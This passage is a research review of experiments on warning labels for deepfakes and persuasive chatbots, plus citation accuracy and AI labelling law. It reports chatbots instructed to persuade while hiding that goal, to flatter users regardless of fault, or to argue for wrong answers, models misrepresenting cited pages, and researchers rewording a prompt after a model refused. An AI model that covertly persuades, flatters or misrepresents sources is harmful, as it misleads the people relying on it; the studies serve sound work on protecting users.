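In a larger follow-up, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 1,250 British adults in each. Everyone read about a hit-and-run crash. Most then watched a deepfake in which a witness accused a fictional politician of being the driver, while a comparison group saw no video. Before watching, some were told in writing that the video was a suspected deepfake and that its content was "likely to be false".

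The warning reduced the accusation's influence in both experiments (partial eta squared = 0.13 and 0.06). But people who saw the warning still rated the politician as guiltier than people who had seen no video, even though the warning also cast doubt on the accusation itself and so was partly a veracity label.

The second experiment tested whether discrediting the witness would help. A voiceover introduced her either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. The unflattering introduction lowered guilt ratings (0.10) but made the warning less effective. The warning had a partial eta squared of 0.064 with the respected witness and 0.010 with the discredited one, probably because people already doubted the discredited witness, which left less influence for the warning to remove. Together, the warning and the unflattering introduction removed only about half of the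 influence the respected witness had without a warning.

If the video is fake, the witness never made the accusation, so her honesty shouldn't matter. Yet the reported test results imply that her honesty still affected guilt ratings among people who saw the warning. They may have thought the video could be real, or judged the woman on screen as if she had really spoken.

### When a fact-check doesn't repair a reputation

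A deepfake can also harm the person it shows, even if viewers don't believe it. *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) studied this through experiments in the United States and the Netherlands in 2021. The experiments used real politicians, which avoids the problem of fictional characters. Petrova (2026) describes the results in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*.

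More than 3,000 adults took part over about a week. In the American deepfake, the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the rioters who had attacked the Capitol. In the Dutch one, the moderate Christian Democrat Sybrand Buma seemed to give an extreme anti-immigration speech. Participants found the deepfakes much less believable than genuine videos, but they still thought less of the politicians after watching them. Opinions fell most among the politicians' own supporters, while opponents already had low opinions of them.

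Some participants then read a fact-check that refuted the video point by point, which further lowered their belief in it but didn't repair the politician's reputation. Other participants read general advice on spotting false news before watching the video, but it had almost no effect on their belief in the video or their opinion of the politician. In this study, a veracity label changed belief in the claim but didn't restore people's opinion of the politician who had supposedly made it.

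According to Petrova, most of the damage had faded by the end of the week, although watching the video twice had made it worse among Americans. Such an attack might therefore matter most just before an election, when opinions have no time to recover. The deepfakes also didn't persuade people of the extreme views they contained.

Spearing and colleagues cite other studies in which corrections often eliminated the effect of false information on people's impressions of someone. They suggest that their own warning did less because people who rejected the accusation had no other culprit for the crash, as in the model-updating explanation of continued influence. This could explain why the accusation continued to influence people, but not why Pelosi's reputation suffered, since rejecting the video of her left no such gap.

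Labels can also make a genuine message less credible without changing people's views on the issue it discusses. In a two-wave experiment by Marquart, with 788 people in the second wave, some participants saw an accusation that an authentic video was misinformation or disinformation. The accusation lowered the video's credibility for at least three days but did not change people's policy preferences.

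### Why labels may fail differently for text and video

A written argument can be sound whoever wrote it, whereas a recorded confession is good evidence only if it is real. A reader who still finds a message's reasons good after learning that an AI wrote it may therefore be responding correctly. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that labels might have more effect on AI messages that rely on personal appeals instead of evidence. For instance, a moving story about the writer's childhood should no longer persuade readers once they know that the writer is an AI.

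By contrast, a deepfake confession gives viewers no reason to think the person is guilty, so a warning should remove all of its influence if they are sure it is fake. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, 37% of the influence remained. This is more worrying than Gallegos and colleagues' finding that a label removed little or none, even though the video warning worked much better than the label.

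One explanation is that images and voices leave impressions that last after people reject what they saw. The study of Pelosi and Buma fits this idea, because viewers thought less of the politicians without believing the videos. Clark and Lewandowsky's results fit it less well, because many participants explained their judgment by citing what Carter had said, for example that he had admitted taking the money. They were using his words as evidence, much as readers keep using a written claim after it has been retracted.

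Video may not be more persuasive than text. *Deepfakes Fool Voters* summarises research with 5,750 Americans in which deepfakes of public officials deceived people no more than false headlines or audio did. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* describes an Irish experiment that presented false stories about politicians as text, audio or video, and video was not clearly more convincing than text. But these comparisons don't show how well people could disregard the fakes after a warning.

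To separate these explanations, researchers could show the same invented confession as a video and as a transcript, each with and without the same warning. If images leave impressions that words don't, the warning should remove less of the video's influence than of the transcript's. If people keep using a claim after learning that it is false, whatever its format, the warning should work about equally well for both.

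## Do warnings about a chatbot protect the people who talk to it?

Unlike a written message or a video, a chatbot can answer a person's objections. A warning about a chatbot might therefore have more effect, because it prompts people to object, or less, because the chatbot can reply. So far, the effect has depended heavily on what the warning says. In two studies, notices that a chatbot might be trying to persuade people cut its influence on political attitudes by about half. Notices saying only that it was an AI, or that it might be biased, had little or no detectable effect.

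### Warnings before a political conversation

Orchinik and Rand tested a warning that language models sometimes make honest mistakes, but can also have motives other than giving accurate information, and that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. They ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans, each of whom then had at least three exchanges with a chatbot. In the first experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy, using either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, xAI's Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 political questions, such as whether to raise the federal minimum wage.

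Across both experiments, the warnings reduced attitude change by 48.1% (interval 36.8% to 59.5%). In the second experiment, some participants also learned which way the chatbot would push them, but this made no detectable difference. The specific warning reduced attitude change by 3.50 points and the general one by 3.23. Based on the test result, though, naming the direction could have made the warning about 3 points stronger or weaker, so the experiment could have missed a large benefit.

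The warnings had no significant effect on trust in generative AI as a whole. Trust fell by an estimated 0.83 points out of 100, with an interval from a fall of 2.35 to a rise of 0.69. The question was about AI in general, so participants may still have thought much worse of the chatbot they had just used. The result therefore may not conflict with the many studies of labels in which people's opinion of the source changes more than their beliefs do, even though it appears to.

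### Did the warnings remove half of the change or a quarter?

Orchinik and Rand also report the result in points. The warnings reduced attitude change by an average of 2.06 points, and the attitudes of people who saw no warning changed by an average of 8.42 points. Dividing the first number by the second gives a reduction of 24%, not 48%.

One reason is that the two averages weight the results differently. Suppose a warning halves attitude change in two experiments, from 4 points to 2 in one and from 12 to 6 in the other. If the first experiment is much larger and gets 90% of the weight, the average reduction is 2.4 points (90% of 2 plus 10% of 6). If the average change without a warning counts both experiments equally, it is 8 points. Dividing 2.4 by 8 gives a 30% reduction, even though the true reduction was 50% in both experiments.

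The pooled effect of 2.06 points is close to the first experiment's result of 1.81 because that experiment was larger and more precise. The average of 8.42 points seems to weight the two experiments more equally.

This may not explain the whole gap. The interval around the 8.42 points is very wide (0.50 to 16.34), which suggests that attitudes moved by roughly 4.4 points in the first experiment and 12.5 in the second. If so, the general warning removed about 41% of the change in the first experiment and 26% in the second, both less than 48%.

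The way the researchers pooled the percentages may have inflated their estimate of how much persuasion the warnings removed. In the second experiment, only about 27 people discussed each topic under each condition. If the unwarned people on one topic changed their minds a lot by chance, the warning would appear to have removed a larger share of the persuasion. That topic would also get more weight, because dividing by a larger number makes its percentage look more precise. Drift in people's answers could bias the percentage the other way. The warnings clearly reduced persuasion, but the estimate of one-half is less certain than its interval suggests.

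### Showing people the chatbot's instructions

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found a reduction of similar size with a much more explicit notice. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked with a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that argued for one of 60 policies. Its instructions were to rely on facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

Some participants saw no notice, and others saw the EU's AI label, which made no important difference. A third group saw the same label with a box explaining that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion. The box named the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions, including the one to hide its goal. A banner repeated the main point throughout the conversation.

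Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a notice and by 6.3 points with the full notice. After adjusting for people's starting views, the researchers estimated that the full notice reduced the rise by 6.77 points (interval 4.36 to 9.19), or 54%. The estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies.

The AI label probably failed because it told people something they already knew. In every group, 98% to 99% of participants correctly said they had talked to a chatbot, and 29.5% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. The chatbot's purpose was less obvious, and people who learned that purpose reported looking for flaws and arguing with the chatbot in their heads more than the others. They also found the chatbot more manipulative, though not significantly more irritating, and supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind it.

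The notice may also have made some people reluctant to admit that the chatbot had changed their opinion, since they had read that it had orders to do so. A measure of behaviour would help rule this out. Orchinik and Rand's first experiment included a choice about a $100 donation, but their main result averages that choice with answers to four questions about attitudes.

### Warning people who believe a conspiracy theory

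In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested a similar warning with a very different kind of belief, conspiracy theories. Each participant described one they found convincing, and OpenAI's GPT-4 then argued against it. The researchers told 132 participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds.

Belief fell by 10.9 points out of 100 among the 333 people who had the standard conversation and by 9.1 points among those who saw the warning. After adjusting for initial belief, the fall was 1.79 points smaller with the warning, with an interval from 6.11 points smaller to 2.48 points larger.

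That interval extends to a loss of 6.11 points, or 56% of the 10.9-point effect, so it doesn't exclude a halving. A halving is near the edge of what the data allow, though, and Costello and colleagues put the probability that at least half of the effect survived the warning at 97% or more. The best estimate is a reduction of 16%. The researchers acknowledge that the smallest reduction the comparison could reliably detect was 53% to 63%, so it could easily have missed a reduction of a quarter or a third.

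A halving of the chatbot's effect is slightly harder to rule out if belief would have fallen a little anyway. In a second experiment, belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 1.4 points among people who talked to an AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. If the same happened in the first experiment, the chatbot caused only about 9.5 of the 10.9 points, and halving its effect would remove about 4.75 points.

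Changing what the chatbot said had a much clearer effect. The researchers instructed it to persuade another 129 people without evidence or reasoned argument. It still said the theory was false, but used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking people to think about the victims of 9/11. Belief fell by only 3.8 points. After adjustment, the fall was 7.17 points smaller than in the standard conversation (interval 2.83 to 11.39), a loss of about two-thirds of the standard conversation's effect.

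This fits the distinction between testimony and argument. Learning that a chatbot is meant to persuade them gives people less reason to take its word, but doesn't refute the evidence it presents. But most participants couldn't have checked that evidence during the conversation. Someone who reads that the steel in a burning building reached 1,000°C has to trust the chatbot or look up the figure.

Trust in AI did seem to matter somewhat. In data from three experiments, the conversation lowered belief by 2.13 points more for each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale. But it still lowered belief by 10.7 points among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average. The researchers measured trust instead of randomly assigning it, so people who trusted AI more may have differed in other ways that made them easier to persuade.

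### Accusing the chatbot of political bias

A warning can also stop a chatbot from correcting someone's mistaken belief. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who each held at least one view that most academic economists reject, such as the view that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1, which was instructed not to make anything up, tried to change their minds over three exchanges.

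Some Republican and Democratic participants first read that the chatbot's training data leaned toward the opposing party. A stronger warning also described political donations and statements by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and included a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

The stronger warning reduced the correction by 28% (interval 16% to 40%) and the milder one by 23% (9% to 35%). Without a warning, 34.4% of people completely reversed their view, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the stronger warning. The stronger warning worked on supporters of both parties, even though the two versions described the same chatbot as biased in opposite directions. A political campaign could therefore use true but selective facts about a chatbot to make people resist accurate information.

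A fourth group read that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to make them balanced, and that people should treat them as helpful tools rather than final authorities. This warning had no detectable effect. The estimated reduction in the correction was about 2%, and the interval excludes a reduction of more than about 17%.

DiGiuseppe and Robison also used a language model to compare transcripts of the conversations. People who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued more with the chatbot than those who saw none. The warning seems to have made them examine the chatbot's arguments more critically, though perhaps also less fairly, rather than simply dismiss it because of its reputation.

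### Sponsored recommendations

People may have less reason to resist persuasion when they are choosing something to buy. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people who frequently read eBooks to choose one to receive after the study. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books in the catalogue as sponsored. Each chatbot ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

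When the chatbot only listed sponsored books first, 26.8% of people chose one, compared with 61.2% when it actively promoted them. Another group learned in advance that the chatbot would promote some books and saw a "Sponsored" label on each of them, but 55.5% still chose a sponsored book.

The fall of 5.7 percentage points was not statistically significant. It was about 17% of what the active promotion had added, and the standard errors imply that the true figure could be as high as 36%, so a halving is unlikely. This result is also less likely to be distorted by people misreporting their opinions, because participants made a real choice.

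But the readers may not have made a mistake. Sponsorship was random, so a sponsored book was as likely to suit them as any other. A chatbot's commercial motive is a reason to doubt its claim that a book is the best available, but not a reason to avoid the book if its description sounds appealing. The labels might matter more if sponsored products were worse or more expensive.

### A chatbot that takes the user's side

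The chatbots described so far tried to change people's minds. Others may reinforce what people already think, a tendency called sycophancy. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to treat whatever the person had done as reasonable and justified.

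Some participants saw a banner above the conversation that said only that the chatbot was AI. A second group's banner added that the chatbot might agree with them "even when you are wrong". A third group's banner included both statements and said that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being. A comparison group saw no banner.

Both warnings about sycophancy lowered people's opinion of the chatbot. They reduced trust in its morality by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11. People also rated it as less objective, by 0.11, and said they would be less likely to use it again. The plain AI banner had no significant effect on any of these ratings.

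None of the banners significantly changed how far people thought they had been in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the conflict. But the researchers had decided in advance to conclude that a banner made no meaningful difference only if the 95% interval excluded an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations or more. In the table, an improvement means feeling less in the right or being more willing to repair the conflict.

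| Banner | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06): on the limit | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14): no meaningful effect |
| May agree when you are wrong | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03): unresolved | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17): unresolved |
| May agree, with harms | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02): unresolved | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09): no meaningful effect |

The longest warning made no meaningful difference to people's willingness to repair the conflict, by the study's own rule. But we can't tell from the results whether either sycophancy warning made people feel less in the right. The figures are also rounded too much to tell whether the plain AI banner met the rule for "no meaningful difference" on that outcome.

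The warnings' effects on opinions of the chatbot and on its influence therefore differ less clearly than the paper's title suggests. The two warnings lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and the feeling of being in the right by almost as much (0.08 and 0.09), though only the drop in objectivity was statistically significant. The evidence for a difference is stronger for the longest warning's effect on willingness to repair, which was estimated at close to zero.

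Everyone in the experiment talked to the sycophantic chatbot, so the results also can't show how much of its influence the warnings removed. If the chatbot made people feel only slightly more justified, a change of 0.09 standard deviations could be a large share of that effect. With a comparison group that talked to a neutral chatbot, researchers could measure that share.

### Learning from a chatbot's mistakes

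People might not need a warning if they could learn from experience which chatbots to trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and could change their answers.

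In the third experiment, some participants talked with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. For each person, the chatbot argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations or for the wrong answer in all four. Half of the participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer to the question that the person had answered correctly with the most confidence. The table shows how many people it persuaded.

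| Chatbot's earlier advice | Saw the correct answers | Did not see them |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Participants who saw the correct answers learned to resist the bad chatbot. Among those who didn't, the chatbot's record made no significant difference, and the bad one talked almost half of them out of a correct answer they had been sure of. The pattern was the same in the second experiment, which used questions that people were unsure about. When people didn't see the correct answers, the chatbot that had always been wrong persuaded 89% of them, and the one that had always been right persuaded 90%.

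Feedback also created a different risk. After seeing the chatbot give four right answers, two-thirds of people followed it when it gave a wrong one. Their trust was reasonable given its record, but it left them poorly protected when its behaviour changed.

Even with feedback, people sometimes trusted a bad chatbot too much. In the first experiment, after people had seen the chatbot give four wrong answers, it still persuaded 61% of them on a question they were unsure about. Someone who starts out thinking that any accuracy rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely should, after four wrong answers, expect the next one to be right only about one time in six. With two possible answers, the best response would be to choose the one the chatbot didn't recommend.

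People's ratings didn't always match their choices. In the second experiment, participants who never saw the correct answers still judged that the bad chatbot had been wrong more often than the good one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but the two were equally persuasive in the last conversation. Participants also struggled to tell why a chatbot was wrong. The bad chatbot in the first experiment had instructions to mislead them, but they rated honest error and deliberate deception as almost equally likely explanations for its false statements (5.7 and 5.9).

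These experiments tested the effect of seeing the adviser make mistakes, not the effect of a warning label. Every participant read that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically, so there was no unwarned group for comparison. That notice resembles the small print under many chatbots. People still accepted false answers after reading it, though it may have stopped some from doing so. It also remains untested whether a label stating the chatbot's record would work as well as watching it make mistakes.

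A few tests of disclaimers have only asked people whether the disclaimers influenced them. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) compared AI-written passages with and without persuasive cues such as urgency and appeals to authority. Participants reported nearly the same influence from the disclaimers in both cases, with averages of 3.26 and 3.23. These ratings are weak evidence about whether disclaimers protect people, because people may not know how much a notice affected them.

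### Why did some warnings work better than others?

The table shows how much of the chatbot's influence each warning removed. A negative figure means that people who saw the warning changed more.

| Study | What the warning told people | Influence removed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* | This chatbot has instructions to change your opinion | 54% | 35% to 73% |
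| Orchinik and Rand | Chatbots can be set up to persuade you | 48% | 37% to 60% |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | This chatbot may be biased against your party | 28% | 16% to 40% |
| Salvi and colleagues | This chatbot will promote some products | 17% | −3% to 36% |
| Costello and colleagues | This chatbot will try to change your mind | 16% | −23% to 56% |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | AI systems may be biased | 2% | −12% to 17% |

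The percentages in four of the rows are the warning's effect divided by the change among unwarned people. For the eBooks, the divisor is the increase that active promotion caused. The intervals in these four rows are somewhat too narrow because they don't include the uncertainty in the divisor.

Low statistical power accounts for some of the apparent conflict. The estimated 16% reduction for conspiracy beliefs is so imprecise that chance could explain why it is smaller than the 48% reduction for political attitudes. Costello and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show that warnings are useless against factual arguments.

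Chance is a much less likely explanation for the difference between Orchinik and Rand's general warning and DiGiuseppe and Robison's notice that AI may be biased. Both studies used GPT-4.1 with American participants, and neither notice accused the chatbot of anything specific. But Orchinik and Rand warned people that chatbots can have motives to persuade, while DiGiuseppe and Robison told them that chatbots may be biased despite their makers' efforts. People may react more strongly to a motive than to a flaw. This would match earlier experiments in which accusing a scientist of dishonesty did more damage to a claim than accusing the scientist of sloppiness.

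The eBook study shows that revealing a chatbot's motive isn't always enough to protect people. Shoppers are used to advertising, and many may not mind a recommendation that also benefits the seller. People may object more to a political campaign that hides its purpose. The shoppers could also read a book's description themselves, so they depended less on the chatbot's honesty.

Orchinik and Rand suggest that warnings may affect factual beliefs differently from political attitudes, and there is good reason to expect this. On a disputed policy, a chatbot can leave out many strong arguments for the other side, so a warning about selective evidence should make people cautious. When a conspiracy theory is false, a chatbot arguing against it has fewer strong arguments to leave out. But warnings can still affect factual beliefs, since DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings weakened the correction of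 economic misconceptions.

A warning about sycophancy may be harder to act on than one about persuasion. Someone who knows that a chatbot is meant to persuade them can look for holes in its argument, as people in the political studies reported doing, but a reply of "you were right" may contain no argument to examine. The reply also matches what the person already believed, so they might still feel justified even if they ignored it completely.

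Flattery can also work on people who recognise it as insincere, according to Chan and Sengupta (2010), which the sycophancy study cites. Feeling understood and cared for may be part of how a sycophantic chatbot influences people, and the banners didn't change how strongly people felt this. People may also accept that a chatbot flatters others but doubt that it is flattering them. Jones and colleagues found that a chatbot was more likely to succeed if it flattered the person, even after they accounted for its other tactics. But they didn't randomly assign flattery, so the chatbot may have flattered some people because they were already starting to agree with it.

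None of these explanations shows whether the warnings improved people's judgment. A warning that halves persuasion helps people if the chatbot is misleading them, but harms them if it is correcting their mistakes. Jones and colleagues tested both true and false claims, but they gave everyone the same notice, so their results can't show whether the notice helped people tell true claims from false ones.

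### Short lessons about AI

A lesson might teach people to judge a chatbot's claims instead of resisting all of them. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants played the part of a language model going through training. The lesson made AI less persuasive to them and seemed to make them more discerning. They resisted potentially manipulative persuasion but viewed ethical recommendations from an AI more favourably.

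*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy lesson improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. But the paper cites Puppart and Aru (2025), who found that a short lesson did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect recommendations from ChatGPT. Students can know that a chatbot makes mistakes without knowing which of its answers are wrong.

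Practice with an accurate chatbot may not build that skill either. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news items were real or fake. A chatbot based on GPT-4o discussed each item with them and argued for the right answer if they were wrong. Their accuracy rose by an average of 21% while they had this help. But when they judged new items alone, their accuracy was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start.

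Rani and colleagues interpret this as a sign of dependence on the chatbot. But everyone in the study used it, so some of the decline could instead reflect tiredness or waning interest. Either way, the participants didn't get better at spotting fake news by themselves. Jones and colleagues' participants learned a narrower skill from feedback, judging how far to trust one particular adviser.

### Newer chatbots

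Most of these experiments used models that newer ones have since replaced. The conspiracy warning was tested only with GPT-4, the sycophancy banners with GPT-4o, and the four wrong answers in a row with GPT-4.5. Warnings about persuasion worked with the newer Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 as well as with GPT-4.1.

Newer models may be harder to resist. In Costello and colleagues' standard conversations, GPT-4 lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 10.9 points and GPT-5.2 by 14.6, though the two experiments differed in other ways. Jones and colleagues found that, on the questions they later reused, GPT-4.5 gave up in 4.6% of the conversations in which it had to defend a false answer, while GPT-5 never did. GPT-5 also flattered people less often but made more misleading statements when arguing for a false answer. However, GPT-5.6 refused to argue for one flat-tax proposal in half of its test runs until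 the researchers reworded it.

More accurate chatbots could also make it harder for people to learn when to be careful. Jones and colleagues found that trust mostly started high and fell only when people saw mistakes. If a chatbot is nearly always right, its users will rarely see a mistake, and its good record will make the occasional false answer more convincing. A warning about its purpose could then be useful, because users can't tell from its past accuracy that someone has newly instructed it to persuade.

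## How should an AI answer disclose the sources of its claims?

The warnings in those experiments described a chatbot's purpose or its general faults. But an AI answer often combines claims from several web pages, some much more reliable than others, and readers can't tell from one notice about the chatbot which claims to doubt. They need to know that an AI wrote the answer, which source each claim rests on, and how reliable that source is.

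Suppose a chatbot says that burglaries rose by 12% after a town changed its streetlights. It could label the answer as AI-written, link to the local *Herald* as the source of the figure, or add a note that the *Herald* got the figure by comparing a winter with a summer. Only the note gives readers a reason to doubt the figure itself. Current laws mostly require the label, and many chatbots provide links, but researchers have hardly tested notes like this one in AI answers.

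### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets the rules for labelling AI content, most of which took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), companies must tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot and clearly label deepfakes and AI-generated text published on matters of public interest. CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements* adds that such text needs a label only if nobody has reviewed it or taken editorial control. A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply.

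Companies that provide generative AI must also mark the text, images, audio and video it produces in a form that software can detect. The European Commission exempts some outputs, including source code and short sequences of numbers, symbols or letters.

Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the AI Omnibus, a July 2026 amendment to the Act, delayed the obligations for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 but left the substance of the transparency rules unchanged. It changed only one transparency deadline. Gleiss Lutz's *Update on AI transparency in advertising* reports that providers had until 2 December 2026 to start marking content from systems on the market before 2 August.

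California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio, but not text. It requires large providers to embed hidden data that identifies the provider and the AI system, to offer users a visible label, and to supply a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed the Act's start from 1 January to 2 August 2026. China's labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, do cover text. They require hidden metadata in AI-generated files and visible labels on many kinds of content.

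All these rules mainly concern whether an AI made something. A provider could comply even if its chatbot cited no sources, or cited a discredited one without comment. The required label may also tell people little they don't know. When researchers tested the EU's label on a persuasive chatbot, nearly everyone already knew they were talking to a machine, and the label made no important difference.

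Content credentials record what made a photo or video and how people have edited it. They follow a technical standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group that includes technology and media companies. Software attaches the record to the file with a signature that lets other software detect tampering. The record doesn't show whether the content is true, since a genuine photograph can illustrate a false story and an AI-made chart can show correct figures. Many websites remove these records when people upload files, so a missing record isn't evidence that a file is fake.

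### Citations that people trust but don't check

Chatbots with web search usually cite the pages they found. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested whether this affects trust. They invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions of their own, which ChatGPT answered in up to three sentences each. Some participants saw no citations, while others saw one or five after each answer. Some of those who saw citations were given links taken at random from other people's questions.

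Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 10, was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. The evidence is weak for Ding and colleagues' conclusion that even random citations raised trust. After they adjusted for participants' characteristics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Random ones raised it by 0.27 points less, a rise of only about 0.13 points, which chance could explain. The analysis also treated each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, so all the results look more certain than they are.

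Participants could see a citation's web address by hovering over it. They did this for only 9.8% of the answers with citations, although 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least one. Those who checked trusted the answers less, perhaps because people who already had doubts were more likely to check.

ChatGPT wrote each answer first, and the researchers then searched Google for related pages, so even the relevant citations weren't the basis of the answers. Readers couldn't tell this from the citations. A page found afterwards might still support the claim, but it doesn't show where the claim came from.

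### How often do citations support the claim?

Whether citations should make readers trust an answer more depends on what the cited pages contain. For *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) asked ten web-searching AI models from five companies 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, on subjects such as medicine, law and personal finance. They downloaded the cited pages and had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, assess 761,495 citations. Its judgments agreed well with human annotators' on samples of 200 (Cohen's kappa of 0.79 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement).

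In 30.6% of citations, the answer distorted the cited page or made a claim the page didn't support at all. In 27.1%, the page was an unsuitable kind of source for the subject, such as a personal blog cited on a medical question. In 5.1%, the page's purpose conflicted with what the user wanted, such as a promotional page cited for a factual question. These faults mostly occurred separately, and the figures imply that about 53% of citations had at least one.

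Models that represented their sources accurately often chose worse ones. Claude Haiku misrepresented the page in 12.3% of its citations and cited unsuitable sources in 30.1%, while GPT-5 misrepresented the page in 42.3% and cited unsuitable sources in 8.0%. A reliability rating beside each link would warn readers about an unsuitable blog, but it would also make a claim that misquotes a government page look more convincing.

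Seo and colleagues consider their failure rates lower bounds, because they couldn't retrieve the pages for 37% of citations and many of the missing pages were on forums. But the rates could also be too high, because an accurate citation would look unsupported if its page had changed or hadn't loaded fully. They also chose subjects where companies have an interest in influencing the answer, so citations may be better on other subjects. Newer models may also have improved.

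These rates limit how much an unopened citation should change a reader's mind. Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and the cited source has an r of 0.8 (an 80% chance of being reliable). If an unreliable source would make the claim half the time, a faithful citation should raise belief to 90%. But if there is a 31% chance that the citation misrepresents the page and so provides no evidence, the chance that the claim comes from a reliable source is 0.8 × 0.69, or about 0.55. Belief should then rise only to 78%.

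### Links, explanations and wrong answers

Links can help people reject wrong answers, at least when the linked pages are good. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 Americans eight difficult questions, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. Before answering each question, participants saw an answer from an invented chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

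| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The negative figures arise because the researchers chose questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study, so Theta's wrong answers often seemed more plausible than its right ones. Explanations increased agreement whether Theta was right or wrong. Links alone lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10.0 points and raised agreement with right ones by 6.2. The rise could be due to chance, but the difference between the two effects was statistically significant.

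Whether a chatbot should add an explanation to its links depends on how often it is right. In the table, links without an explanation produced the largest difference between right and wrong answers. But if the chatbot were right 90% of the time and people reacted as they did here, 74% of their answers would be correct with both an explanation and links, compared with 69% with links alone. Links alone would do better only if the chatbot were right less than about 57% of the time. Adding links to an explanation appeared to help in either case.

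Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they opened a link, 24.2% if they had links but ignored them, and 19.5% if they had none. People chose whether to open the links, so those who did may already have been more careful. Even people who opened a link accepted most of the wrong answers.

The links were also unusually helpful because they led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, so a reader who opened one could often see that Theta was wrong. If a chatbot takes its error from the page it cites, opening the link will seem to confirm the error. Links also made people more confident in their final answers when Theta was wrong. When Theta gave no explanation, their average confidence was 5.43 out of 7 with links and 4.92 without them.

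People did notice some problems they could see without opening a link. One wrong answer claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained a contradiction, so the difference may partly be due to the particular questions. But the result gives some reason to put evidence against a claim in the answer itself, where readers will see it.

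### Confidence labels and source icons

Some designers have proposed showing how confident the chatbot is. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested this with 5,151 Americans who used AI at least monthly. Each saw a screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to one question, about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The wrong drug answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg.

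The answers came with a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a more prominent message about confidence, icons showing sources, or icons with a sentence about how much the sources agreed. Some had no indicator. Participants rated the accuracy of the answers from 1 to 5.

The type of indicator made very little difference to how accurate people thought the answer was (partial eta squared = 0.002), and no two types differed significantly. The confidence level it showed mattered slightly more. Answers marked as high confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked as low confidence averaged 3.62. This gap was about as large as the one between right answers (3.78) and wrong ones (3.63).

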